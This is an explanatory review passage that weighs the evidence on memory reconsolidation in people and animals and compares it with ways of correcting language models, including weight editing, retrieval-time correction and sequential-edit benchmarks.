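Other researchers have reported successes. *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* used unpleasant sounds instead of shocks, and Chalkia and colleagues count it among the studies that found a benefit. Overall, they counted about as many successes as failures, in people and in other animals. Some brain-imaging studies also found different activity after extinction with a reminder than after ordinary extinction. But those studies had only 19 to 45 participants, and several of the successful studies excluded many people.

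A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto found that the reminder had a small to moderate benefit for fear in humans and no significant benefit in other animals. For memories of rewards, it found a large benefit in animals but too few human studies to say much. The human estimate for spontaneous recovery, 0.53 standard deviations, came from only three studies. One was Schiller's experiment. Another, by Meir Drexler and colleagues, had reported no benefit, but the meta-analysis gave it a positive effect of 0.59. Only one of these two calculations adjusted for small differences between the groups at the end of extinction.

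Clinical results have mostly been disappointing. Chalkia and colleagues list three studies of anxious or phobic people in which the reminder added nothing to extinction, and one by Telch and colleagues in which it seemed to help. These results cast doubt on the idea that a reminder before exposure therapy makes its effects permanent, but not on the therapy itself.

By 2026, the evidence had shifted further against the procedure. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 242 articles in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* and concluded that only a minority of later studies had replicated Schiller's result. One of the exceptions had 219 participants, more than Chalkia's analysis, and found that a reminder ten minutes before extinction had a small benefit that lasted 90 days. Another study found that two reminders helped but one or four did not, which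 resembles Sevenster's result with propranolol. The studies differed too much for the review to combine their effect sizes, so it can't provide a new estimate of the average benefit.

### Seven attempts with learned sequences

The best-known evidence for reconsolidation outside fear research came from a 2003 experiment by Walker and colleagues, in which 16 people learned to type a short sequence of digits, such as 41342. A day later, they practised it briefly and then learned a second sequence. On the third day, their accuracy on the first sequence had fallen by about 57%. People who learned the second sequence without practising the first beforehand showed no loss. Recalling the old sequence seemed to have allowed the new one to overwrite it.

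*Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation* (Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks, 2016) repeated the experiment four times with 64 people in total. One version used the original researchers' software, and two others made the task harder. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on average from the second day to the third, and speed rose by about 4%. The accuracy results were 5.7 times as probable if there was no effect as under the reconsolidation hypothesis. Including the original experiment reduced this ratio to 2.1, which is only weak evidence of no effect. For speed, the ratio was 31 even with the original experiment included.

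In three further experiments, 48 people memorized strings resembling phone numbers or passwords. The researchers scored recall from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the correct string. People who recalled the old string before learning a new one scored 0.64 on the last day, and those who had no reminder scored 0.49. Reconsolidation predicts a difference in the opposite direction, but the result agrees with much other research showing that recalling something tends to protect it.

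Walker and Stickgold responded that participants in the replications varied more in age and in the time of day of their sessions, that some received different instructions, and that those in one experiment improved less overnight. They also cited two independent replications and hundreds of animal studies. In *Reply to Walker and Stickgold*, Hardwicke and Shanks answered that age and session time were unrelated to the results. Two of their experiments used the original instructions, and three produced normal overnight improvement, yet none showed the effect.

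Hardwicke and Shanks also disputed the two independent replications. People in those studies improved slightly from the second day to the third, though less than a comparison group, whereas Walker and colleagues had reported a large loss. Hardwicke and Shanks accepted that an unrecognized difference might still explain the failures to replicate, but argued that this explanation would need to be tested in a new experiment.

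### When the original laboratory tried again

Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, repeated Sevenster's propranolol experiment in the same Amsterdam laboratory. They showed each of 91 people one, two or four pictures without a shock, then gave them propranolol. They measured fear by how strongly people startled at a loud noise while looking at a picture. They expected only the two-picture group to lose its fear.

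On the third day, none of the groups startled more at the shock picture than at a safe one. This result does not show that propranolol worked, because the difference disappeared when startle at the safe picture increased, not because people startled less at the shock picture. After three unexpected shocks, all three groups again startled more at the shock picture.

The experiment can't cleanly test the original claim, because the one-picture and four-picture groups should have kept their normal difference in fear but didn't. The reminder may also have failed to surprise people, because the two-picture group didn't lower its expectation of a shock as the original participants had. Stemerding and colleagues looked at the 13 people in that group who did lower their expectation, but found no sign of an effect in them either. The researchers had also replaced the original pictures of a spider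 and a gun with abstract patterns, and had explained the shock rule more explicitly.

In another Amsterdam experiment, *Better, worse, or different than expected*, Gerlicher, Verweij and Kindt (2022) avoided the problem with the comparison groups. In training, a shock followed every presentation of the picture. The next day, one group of 20 saw the picture without the shock, which should have surprised them. A second group received an equally unpleasant shock to a different part of the body, and a third received the shock it expected. All 60 people then took propranolol. The fear remained intact in all three groups, so there was a normal fear memory for the drug to weaken, but the drug didn't weaken it, even after the kind of surprise that had worked before.

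Earlier studies had raised similar doubts. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* reported no effect of propranolol in either of two reminder settings. In *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, people who took the drug feared the picture in the reminder less than another picture that had also predicted a shock. Compared with people who took a placebo, however, they feared the reminded picture no less and the other picture more. Without the placebo group, the difference between the two pictures would have looked like a successful erasure.

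### Why the boundary conditions are hard to test

Boundary conditions could explain many of these failures, but nobody can measure directly whether a person's memory has become unstable. As Stemerding and colleagues acknowledge, researchers infer this instability from reduced fear the next day. If the fear remains, they can conclude either that the theory is wrong or that the reminder failed to destabilize the memory. Changes in a person's expectations might show whether a prediction error occurred, but the 13 people in the Amsterdam experiment whose expectations fell kept their fear.

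Boundary conditions can still be informative. Rossato's experiment tested one directly by comparing reminders with and without new information under the same drug. A condition that researchers propose only after a failed replication has much weaker support. Chalkia and colleagues argue that such conditions can explain failures only if the original result can be repeated in its original form, and they could not repeat it.

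In some rat experiments, extinction worked better when the separate presentation of the tone came after it instead of before. This is difficult to explain by reconsolidation, because a reminder that comes afterwards can't have made the memory unstable during extinction. The ten-minute break may sometimes help for a different reason, such as the spacing of the trials.

### Lost memories or lost access?

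When an animal stops responding to a tone, it may have lost the memory or only the ability to recall it. Reconsolidation theory holds that the stored memory was damaged. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio have proposed instead that the memory survives but the animal can't recall it under ordinary conditions. Hardwicke and colleagues note that psychologists have long had the same disagreement about ordinary forgetting, and that seemingly lost memories often return when conditions for recall are better.

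In one version of the access account, an animal that recalls a memory just before receiving a drug might store the feeling of being drugged as part of the memory. When the animal is tested the next day without the drug, an important cue is missing. This version predicts that a second dose before the test would bring the memory back, which couldn't happen if the first dose had destroyed it.

*Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* (Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers have observed this recovery in animals given more potent drugs than propranolol. These experiments show that at least some of the amnesia after a reminder comes from lost access to the memory. *Re-stepping into the same river* reports that even protein-blocking drugs injected directly into the brain may impair performance only temporarily. Recovery over time is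 weaker evidence of lost access than recovery after a second dose, because a partly damaged memory might also recover over time.

Neither account is likely to explain every case. The access account still has to explain why the drug usually has to be given after a reminder, and reconsolidation theory has to explain why some of the lost memories return. A failure to respond doesn't by itself show that a memory is gone, because a different cue or a later test might still bring it back. Other approaches include theories of when the brain overwrites a memory and experiments from 2026 that attempted erasure.

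Fear is well known to return after extinction, so an animal can stop responding to a cue while much of the original memory remains. There is considerable evidence from animals that a treatment given after a reminder can impair a memory that would otherwise have resisted it, but not that the treatment permanently removes the memory. Evidence that new learning after a reminder rewrites human memories is much weaker. Close replications of the best-known fear and typing experiments failed, and the successful studies have not yet produced consistent results on which reminders work. In Discover's *Does Memory Reconsolidation Exist?*, Hardwicke conceded that there might be "signal amongst the noise in this field", but wasn't sure.

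## When does a brain overwrite a memory, and does the comparison with AI models hold?

If a rat has learned that a tone predicts a shock and then hears the tone alone, the familiar situation may have changed, and the rat should revise what it knows. But if the rat is in a different situation that happens to include the same tone, it should keep the old memory and form a new one. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical theory of this choice. In this theory, each situation is a "latent cause", a hidden state of the world that produces tones and shocks. The rat infers which cause is at work and updates the memory tied to it, or forms a new memory if no known cause fits.

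### How likely is the old cause?

Before considering whether a shock occurred, the rat has a prior probability for each cause. The theory assumes that situations tend to last, so recent events count for more:

P(old cause k) ∝ Σ 1/(time since each earlier trial assigned to k)

P(new cause) ∝ α.

The parameter α sets how readily the animal infers a new cause. Gershman and colleagues used 0.1.

Suppose a rat had three training trials 25 hours ago and assigned them all to one cause. That cause scores 3 × 1/25 = 0.12, so its prior is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.1) = 0.55. If the rat also heard a reminder one hour ago and assigned it to the same cause, the score rises by 1 and the prior becomes 1.12/1.22 = 0.92. If the rat assigned the reminder to a new cause instead, the old cause would have a prior of only 0.10. (Hours make the arithmetic easy to follow. The published simulations treat 24 hours as 20 units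 of time.)

These priors don't account for the missing shock. If the rat expects a shock of strength 1, then with the published noise variance of 0.4, the shock's absence is exp(−1/0.8) = 0.29 times as likely under the old cause as under a cause that predicts no shock. This lowers the old cause's probability from 0.55 to 0.26, but from 0.92 only to 0.76. The old memory is therefore still the more likely one to change after a reminder that the rat has linked to its training.

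### Why the pause after the reminder matters

A rat has to learn two things that depend on each other: which cause produced an event, and how strongly each cause links the tone to a shock. In the theory, it alternates between them. It first calculates the probability q that a given cause was active. It then adjusts that cause's weight w, the strength of its link between tone and shock:

w ← w + ηq(r − w),

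where r is 1 if a shock occurred and 0 if it didn't, and η is a learning rate of 0.3. The lower weight makes the missing shock less surprising, which raises q, so the next adjustment is larger than it would otherwise have been.

Gershman and colleagues assume that an animal repeats this cycle up to three times if it has a quiet interval after a trial. Under their settings, with three training trials a day earlier and a starting weight of 1, the first pass gives the old cause a probability of 41% and lowers its weight to 0.88. The second gives 48% and 0.75, and the third gives 54% and 0.63. These probabilities also take into account how well each cause predicts the tone. In ordinary extinction, the next tone comes after a single pass, when a new cause is still more likely, and the animal attributes later trials to that new cause. After a pause, the old cause is more likely, so extinction lowers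 its weight further.

If the pause is too long, the advantage is lost because the reminder is no longer recent. In the example in hours, the old cause's prior would be 0.73 six hours after the reminder, instead of 0.92.

This explains how a tone without a shock could work as a reminder in one procedure and as an ordinary extinction trial in another. But the simulated pauses were 3 and 100 units, or about 3.6 hours and five days by the paper's conversion, while the experimenters had compared pauses of up to an hour with pauses of six hours. The model therefore reproduces a time window but not its length. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* found a similar window in another model, but that model is built on much the same Bayesian framework, so the agreement adds little independent support.

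### What else the theory explains

Older memories are harder to change because their causes have low priors. If the three training trials had been 29 days ago instead of 25 hours ago, the old cause's prior would be 0.04. Gershman and colleagues use this to explain why, in one experiment, the procedure did not help mice that were reminded after 29 days.

The theory also explains spontaneous recovery. Suppose extinction took place a day after training, with equal numbers of trials. One day after extinction, the extinction cause is twice as likely as the training cause. After 30 days, the two sessions are almost equally long ago, so the extinction cause is only about 3% more likely and some of the fear returns.

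A larger surprise can change the old weight more, but it also makes the rat more likely to infer a new cause and leave the old weight nearly unchanged. With a prior of 0.55, an unmet expectation of 0.2 changes the old weight by about 0.03 in one pass, and an unmet expectation of 1 changes it by 0.08. An unmet expectation of 2 changes it by only 0.005, because the rat then almost certainly infers a new cause. A reminder meant to change an old memory should therefore be somewhat surprising, but not too surprising. Sevenster and colleagues reported this pattern for propranolol, but the same laboratory later failed to replicate it.

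Some evidence for the role of surprise comes from outside fear research. In an experiment that Sinclair and Barense (2019) describe in *Prediction Error and Memory Reactivation*, people watched 18 short videos of events such as a baseball player hitting a home run. The next day, they saw half the videos in full and half cut off just before the outcome, then watched 18 new ones. On the third day, they mixed more details from the new videos into their accounts of the interrupted videos than into their accounts of the complete ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers alternated old and new videos without a pause.

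But a false detail in a recollection doesn't show that the original detail is gone. The reminder might have brought back the mental context of the first day, so that people linked the new videos to that context. Sinclair and Barense acknowledge this alternative and note that there is no direct evidence of reconsolidation at the level of cells in humans.

Researchers still use the hidden-cause theory. Huang, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease*, fitted it to the behaviour of individual mice. Mice with Alzheimer's-like changes showed less return of fear after an unexpected shock, which in the fitted models resulted from grouping events too broadly or separating them too finely. For one healthy mouse, the best fit raised α to 2.4, 24 times the original setting, and the number of passes from three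 to nine. A model this flexible can match many patterns of behaviour, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right.

A more serious problem is that the theory's most striking success was explaining an effect that has proved hard to repeat. Gershman and colleagues attributed two early failures to repeat it to an old memory and a change of room. Neither explanation applies to Chalkia and colleagues' failed replication in people, which followed the original three-day schedule.

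### Sugar without the tone

In January 2026, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested a different explanation of why extinction leaves the old memory intact. They proposed that an animal mainly stores how often a reward came after a cue, looking back from the reward. It then calculates what to expect from the cue using Bayes' rule:

P(A → sugar) = P(A ← sugar) × P(sugar)/P(A).

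The left side is the chance that sugar will follow tone A. P(A ← sugar) is the share of sugar rewards that A preceded.

Suppose a mouse hears tones A and B 100 times each and gets sugar after half of each. A precedes half the rewards, and there are as many rewards as A tones, so the mouse expects sugar after A with probability 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the sugar stops after both tones, the ratio of rewards to A tones falls to zero, and so does the expectation. But the mouse can update the share of rewards that A preceded only when it gets a reward, so that share stays at 0.5 and the expectation returns as soon as the sugar does. If the sugar stops after A but continues after B, the share falls toward zero, and the mouse has to learn about A again from the beginning.

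Jeong and colleagues trained mice on both tones and measured how much they licked before the sugar was due. They then divided the mice into groups and extinguished the response to A differently in each. Next, all groups heard both tones without sugar, and then the original training resumed.

| While A was unrewarded, or afterward | Relearning A | Relearning B |
|---|---|---|
| No sugar at all | Faster than the first time | Faster than the first time |
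| B trials, half with sugar, mixed with the A trials | About as slow as the first time | Faster than the first time |
| The same, with dopamine neurons suppressed after each reward | Fast | Fast |
| Five daily sessions of A alone, then sessions of B, half with sugar | Slow | Faster than the first time |
| A alone, then sugar with no tone | Slow | Slow |

Giving the outcome without the cue appeared to erase the association, but giving the cue without the outcome didn't. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed B, the mice consumed the sugar normally but kept their memory of A. Control mice, which received the same light but lacked the light-sensitive protein, relearned A slowly. The dopamine released at the reward therefore seems necessary for the old association to weaken.

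Simpler versions with alcohol and with foot shocks gave similar results. The shock result seems to conflict with reinstatement, in which fear returns after unexpected shocks. The formula could explain both effects if a few shocks quickly restore the expected rate of shocks, while many more are needed to lower the share of shocks that follow the tone.

### Do the mouse experiments refute the hidden-cause theory?

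Jeong and colleagues simulated several hidden-cause models. The Bayesian ones, from the same family as Gershman's theory, didn't reproduce the difference between mice that got no sugar and mice that got sugar after B. An older model by Redish and colleagues did. In that model, rewarded B trials make the sessions resemble training, so the mouse keeps inferring the same cause as in training and unlearns A under that cause. The model didn't predict the effect of suppressing dopamine, though Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this failure might be due to the model's details.

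The mice that heard A alone for five days provide a more general test. By then they had stopped licking to A, like the mice that never had sugar, so a hidden-cause model should already have stored A's original association safely. The later rewards came more than two days after A had lost its effect, in sessions where A never played. In Gershman's theory, a cue's weight changes in proportion to the cue's strength, so the weight of an absent tone can't change. The mice nevertheless relearned A slowly.

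A hidden-cause theory might still explain this if the B sessions changed which tones the mouse associates with the training cause. Tone A would then be less likely to remind the mouse of that cause, and relearning would be slow even though the old weight survived. The experiment is strong evidence against the theory's standard account of when memories change, but slow relearning can't fully distinguish a lost memory from one that is hard to reach.

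One result also suggests that the mice learned something new. Seven of the 19 that had sugar after B during extinction never relearned A, although all had learned it the first time. If erasure had only returned them to their original state, they should have learned it again. Jeong and colleagues suggest that unlearning an association makes a mouse more hesitant to act on it later. The mice may also have learned that A does not help predict sugar.

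The alternative theory also has difficulties. Qian and colleagues found that rewards with no cue weaken an existing association more than rewards that follow another cue do. To explain this, Jeong and colleagues added the assumption that animals partly treat cues for the same reward as equivalent.

The two theories give opposite explanations of extinction after a reminder. According to Gershman and colleagues, the pause makes the animal attribute extinction to the old cause, so the old memory changes. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the unusual timing makes the animal infer a new setting, which leaves the memory intact but harder to retrieve. If so, restoring the original timing should bring back the fear.

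### Is retrieval-time correction like reconsolidation?

Any parallel between these findings and ways of correcting a language model is inferred from how each works, and none of the experiments above tested it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing brains and models through shared questions, such as how new information affects old information, without matching parts of one to parts of the other.

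On that basis, correcting a model with retrieved text isn't reconsolidation, because reading doesn't change the model's weights. There is a mathematical complication. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that text in the prompt has the same effect on a layer's output as a temporary change to the weights:

ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ/‖a‖².

Here W is the first matrix of a feed-forward layer, a is the vector it would receive without the text, and d is what the text adds to that vector. This has the same form as the ROME update when C is the identity, with Wd replacing the gap r and a replacing the key k. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result and tested it on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

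But the model never computes this change. The change differs for each token and disappears when the text leaves the prompt. Reconsolidation, by contrast, would leave the memory altered after the reminder was gone. If the next conversation doesn't include the press release about Tom Berg, the model will answer "Ada Lind" as it did before.

Retrieval-time correction is closer to the traditional view of extinction, in which a second memory competes with the first and leaves it intact. When the search fails, the model answers "Ada Lind" again, much as a rat's fear returns when the rat is put back in the training room. Unlike the rat, which has stored both memories in its brain, the model has stored only the old fact and reads the new one each time.

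Side memories are a closer match because they keep the correction as a trained part of the system. GRACE has a rule similar to α, which adds a new entry when no stored key is close enough to the new question. In both cases, separating similar situations too readily causes different errors from grouping them too readily. *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* (Marcos, 2026) reports a comparable trade-off in mice. Reducing inhibition in part of the hippocampus while the mice learned overlapping experiences helped them tell those experiences apart later, but made their memories more vulnerable to interference.

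The resemblance is limited even here. With GRACE, an operator decides that an answer needs correcting, whereas the rat must infer from its own experience that something has changed. The model's old answer also doesn't become more likely with time alone, because neither the weights nor the stored corrections change by themselves.

### Is weight editing like rewriting a memory?

Weight editing is closer to changing the original memory, because it alters the weights that produce the answer. But it doesn't require a reminder. ROME runs the model on text that includes "Norvia" to calculate the change, but this doesn't make the weights temporarily easier to alter. The edit is the same whether a user last asked about Norvia ten minutes ago or never, because ROME's equation has no term for time since recall or for surprise at the old answer.

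An edit may also leave the old fact partly in place, since models often have several routes to the same answer. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* found that AlphaEdit changed what the model had stored in a first round of edits, while RLEdit and UltraEdit did so for only a small share of facts. So whether weight editing replaces a memory depends on the method.

An AI memory store resembles reconsolidation in form only if the system rewrites entries when it uses them, by recalling an entry, comparing it with new information and saving a changed version. *ZenBrain* (2026), a memory design for AI agents, sets explicit thresholds for this. A prediction error below 0.1 confirms the entry, a larger error up to 0.7 revises it, and anything higher creates a new entry. This resembles the choice in the hidden-cause theory between revising an old memory and adding a new one, although ZenBrain's safeguard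 for stable memories doesn't work as intended. ERASE comes close, but it revises its store when a document arrives, not when someone asks a question.

### Which predictions carry over?

The predictions that carry over from brains to AI models depend on where a correction is stored, and they can be derived without evidence from brains. If a correction is applied only at retrieval, removing it should fully restore the old answer. A store that rewrites entries when they are used can replace a correct entry with a wrong one, while a store that only adds entries keeps the original but accumulates conflicts. A model may still retain the old fact even if it answers the edited question correctly.

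Animal research offers ways to test that last point. Jeong and colleagues measured how quickly mice relearned an association, and researchers could do the same with an edited model. They could fine-tune it on "Ada Lind is Norvia's chief executive" and on a false statement it had never learned about another company, after checking that it gave both answers about equally low probability. If it learned the statement about Lind much faster, some of the old fact had probably survived. Similar speeds would be weaker evidence of erasure, because the edit might also have made the old answer harder to relearn.

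The mouse experiments also suggest testing an edited fact in both directions. After an edit changes the answer to "Who is the chief executive of Norvia?", a tester could ask which company Ada Lind leads. This test is useful regardless of how the brain works. But the mouse results don't justify predicting that training on Lind's name without Norvia's would erase the link between them, because an edited model has no counterpart to the dopamine-dependent learning that Jeong and colleagues found.

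This research gives no reason to think that asking a model for the old answer before an edit will make the edit last, or that an operator has six hours to make it. It also gives no reason to expect facts to resist editing because of their age or to change most easily at a moderate level of surprise. The evidence for such limits is disputed even in people and animals, and editing methods have no mechanism that would produce them. A successful edit to a language model, in turn, shows only that the model's stored associations can change, which was already known. It is not evidence that a reminder makes human memories unstable.

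## What happens as corrections accumulate?

A correction written into the weights slightly changes what the model computes about other subjects. The total effect of many corrections depends on whether these changes point in the same direction. Suppose each correction moves the model's representation of an unrelated company by 0.1% of its normal size. If all the moves are in the same direction, 1,000 corrections move it by 100%. If the directions are random, the moves mostly cancel, and the total is about √1,000 × 0.1%, or 3%.

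Corrections in a text store don't add up like this, but they compete with one another whenever a question arrives.

### When a small change is relatively large

At the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Ren and colleagues presented a theory of why weight edits do so much damage. A feed-forward layer's output is a vector that varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. An edit that moves the output equally far in both kinds of direction makes a much bigger relative difference in those where it hardly varies.

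To measure this, they ran n = 100,000 texts through a model and split the layer's outputs into perpendicular directions. The singular value σₖ measures how much the outputs vary along direction k, and σₖ/√n is the typical size of the signal there. If an edit moves the output by cₖ along that direction, the relative change is

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ.

Suppose an edit moves the output by 0.1 in each of two directions. If the signal is normally about 10 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second, R is 0.01 in the first and 10 in the second. In the theory's worst case, T edits all push the same way and R becomes T times as large.

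The theory assumes that some directions are very weak, that a single edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay fixed from one edit to the next. The last assumption soon fails because the weak directions shift as edits accumulate. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the real damage to be worse than their formula predicts. They also caution that a large R is a risk and not a failure in itself, and call their framework "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory".

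Their measurements support this claim less well than they suggest. After a single edit to Llama 3.1 8B with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, R exceeded 1 in at least 4,093 of 4,096 directions at each of six layers. By this measure, the change was larger than the normal signal almost everywhere, yet the edited models still answered about 80% of the corrected questions. MEND pushed R above 1 in at most 14 directions at the layers it edits, but it was the first method to fail. So R after one edit doesn't predict which methods will last.

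The measurements may also contain an artefact. From layer 10 to layer 30, the average size of the change was the same to two decimal places for all three locate-then-edit methods, even though ROME edits one layer and the others edit several.

As edits accumulated, a larger R was associated with lower reliability for ROME and MEMIT (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96), though not for AlphaEdit (−0.20). But R and the number of failures both tend to rise with the number of edits, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

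### After more than a thousand corrections

The benchmark in the same paper is more informative than the theory. Ren and colleagues tested eleven methods on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, applying corrections one at a time. The models generated their answers freely, and the researchers used another language model, Qwen2.5 72B, to judge whether each answer meant the same as the target. Its judgments matched human judgments in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

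The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after every correction in the ZsRE test set, which has more than 1,000.

| Method | Corrected questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions | Dependent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME, MEMIT, MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| WISE | 2.8% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
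| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR (retrieved text) | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

The scores on unrelated questions are low partly because they measure agreement with the dataset's reference answers. The uncorrected model scored 14.3%, and correcting it with AlphaEdit lowered that score by about two fifths.

The methods failed at very different points. ROME scored 80% on corrected questions after one correction, 43% after 20 and 2% after 50, much as Singh found with older models. MEMIT still scored 71% after 500 corrections but 0% after 1,000. AlphaEdit declined gradually, from 84% after 200 to 74% after 1,000. Scores also collapsed on larger models. On Qwen3 14B, ROME fell from 68.5% for single corrections to 0.1% for the full sequence.

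AlphaEdit's result also depends on its penalty for large changes. In a separate test with a weak penalty, it scored 86.6% on single corrections and 37.2% after the full sequence. With a penalty ten times as strong, it scored 65.0% on single corrections and 66.7% after the full sequence. An operator who tuned the method on single corrections would therefore choose the weak penalty, which is the wrong setting for a long sequence. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, AlphaEdit scored almost zero after the full sequence with either setting.

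Ren and colleagues also gave the edited models SCR's retrieved statements. On dependent questions with SCR, the original model scored 46.4% and the model edited with AlphaEdit scored 26.8%. Both models could use the same store, so the edits had probably made the model worse at reasoning from text. The gap had been 4.5 points after only 100 corrections. Models edited with ROME scored zero from 100 corrections onward, even with the right statements available, so an operator can't rely on retrieval to restore the performance of a model damaged by editing.

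He, Song and Sun developed SCR and, with two others, wrote this benchmark. They describe SCR as a reference point, not a competitor, but it is the only method in the comparison that retrieves text, and the setup suits it because the store holds one clean statement for each tested fact and no outdated documents. The benchmark also leaves out RLEdit and UltraEdit, the weight editors with the best reported results on long sequences. Other researchers have confirmed ROME's collapse, but the size of SCR's lead over AlphaEdit still needs an independent check.

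### Reasoning, mathematics and events

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, which gives it more chances to return to the old fact. The table shows Ren and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, apparently with 100 corrections from ZsRE.

| Method | Corrected questions, single edits | Corrected questions, full sequence | Reworded questions, full sequence | Dependent questions, full sequence |
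|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| ROME | 36% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 46% | 35% | 8% |
| GRACE | 31% | 38% | 3% | 4% |
| SCR | 85% | 90% | 90% | 45% |

In one case, the edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model's reasoning began with "Dagobert?", continued with "Wait, no", and ended with Clovis I, a Frankish king. The edit had changed the first word the model produced but not the knowledge it used to check that word. This correction was deliberately false, which may partly explain why the model rejected it. But a model could also reject a true correction, because the rest of its knowledge about Norvia still fits Ada Lind.

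The mathematics results don't support the paper's general conclusion that weight editing consistently damages a model's core abilities. Before editing, the DeepSeek model averaged 53.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. With AlphaEdit, it averaged 53.9% after 10 corrections and 53.1% after 100. With ROME, it averaged 50.7% after 10 corrections and zero after 100, and with MEND it scored zero after 10 and after 100. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, AlphaEdit's score fell by four points after 100 corrections, but that is only eight questions. Ren and colleagues did not report these tests beyond 100 corrections, and on Llama, AlphaEdit's decline began only after several hundred.

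A single news event often changes several facts. In one example from the paper, a man founds a company in Bergen and appoints its chief executive. GPT-4o split each event into separate facts for the weight editors, while SCR received the original text. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit raised the score on questions about the events from 7.1% to 14.2%, but lowered the score on unrelated questions from 56.7% to 20.0%. SCR scored 53.0% on the event questions and 50.9% on the unrelated ones. Some of the gap may come from information lost in the splitting, but an operator who edits weights one fact at a time would lose that information too.

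### Why some weight editors last longer

UltraEdit and RLEdit both rescale their gradients with running averages, and Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why this helps. They divide each correction's gradient into a part that all corrections share and a part specific to the fact being corrected. If the shared part is not removed, every update pushes the weights in the same direction, which is the worst case in Ren and colleagues' theory. Subtracting the running average removes most of the shared part, leaving mainly the specific parts, which tend to be nearly perpendicular for unrelated corrections.

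Suppose each update has a shared part of size 0.1 and a specific part of size 1 in a random direction. After 10,000 updates, the shared parts add up to 1,000 and the specific parts to only about 100, so the shared parts cause most of the damage even though they look negligible in any single update.

Measurements on GPT-J fit this explanation. Successive updates from UltraEdit and from StableEdit, Ma and colleagues' own method, were nearly perpendicular with the rescaling and far from perpendicular without it.

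The formal proof is less convincing. It assumes that all corrections come from the same distribution, which is unlikely for a stream of news, and that the gradients' statistics change less and less over time. Ma and colleagues checked the second assumption by showing that their running estimates settled. But after N corrections, a new batch of n moves a running average by only n/N of the difference between the batch and the average, so the estimates would settle even if the gradients kept drifting.

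Removing the rescaling from StableEdit also didn't damage the model the way ROME does. Without rescaling, Mistral 7B scored 39.13% on the corrected questions, compared with 39.14% for the unedited model, apparently because the updates were too small to store the corrections.

Ma and colleagues tested StableEdit on streams of up to 2 million corrections. One test used WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of more than 500,000 questions built from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. On Llama 3 8B, StableEdit's score on corrected questions fell from 81.2% after about 17,000 corrections to 72.4% after 500,000, while UltraEdit's fell from 79.6% to 69.0%. Both declined more slowly than ROME or MEMIT.

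The corrections carried over less well to questions that combine two facts. About 17,000 corrections with StableEdit raised Mistral 7B's score on direct questions from 39.1% to 78.9%, but raised its score on these two-step questions only from 29.9% to 37.2%.

*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduced interference by changing fewer layers. It builds on RLEdit, adding a second network that uses the gradients for each correction to select half of the available layers. During training, this network is rewarded according to how much better the result is than if every layer had been changed.

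After 8,000 corrections to Llama 3 8B, applied one at a time, HiEdit scored 82.1% on corrected questions and RLEdit 81.4%. The difference was larger on unrelated questions (48.4% against 42.7%) and on the earliest corrections (75.2% against 70.7%). When Wang and colleagues chose the layers to edit at random instead, the score was still at least 80% on corrected questions but fell to between 30% and 34% on unrelated ones. So even if many layers work about equally well for writing a fact, as Hase and colleagues found, the choice of layers still affects how much else changes.

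### Why the two sets of results disagree

AlphaEdit appears in all three studies, with the same dataset and closely related 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and its scores have little in common.

| Study | Corrections | Corrections per update | How answers were scored | AlphaEdit on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 20,000 | 100 | Token matches | 86.1% |
| Wang and colleagues (*HiEdit*) | 8,000 | 1 | Token matches | 16.2% |
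| Ren and colleagues | More than 1,000 | 1 | Free generation with a judge | 69.5% |

The number of corrections is a poor measure of how often a model's weights have changed, because one update can write many corrections. Ma and colleagues' 20,000 corrections changed the weights 200 times, while the 8,000 in the HiEdit study changed them 8,000 times. In Ren and colleagues' test, MEMIT collapsed within 1,000 separate updates, although it had earlier written 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single batch. An operator could avoid stacking updates by keeping the original weights and writing the whole list of corrections into them again whenever the list grows. Each release would then need a full new edit, and a batch can still become too large for the method.

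Differences in scoring explain another part of the disagreement. On ZsRE, the unedited model got 36.8% of the corrected questions right in Ma and colleagues' test, and an almost identical model got 2.7% in Ren and colleagues' test. Token matching therefore gave the first model more than a third of the available score before any corrections.

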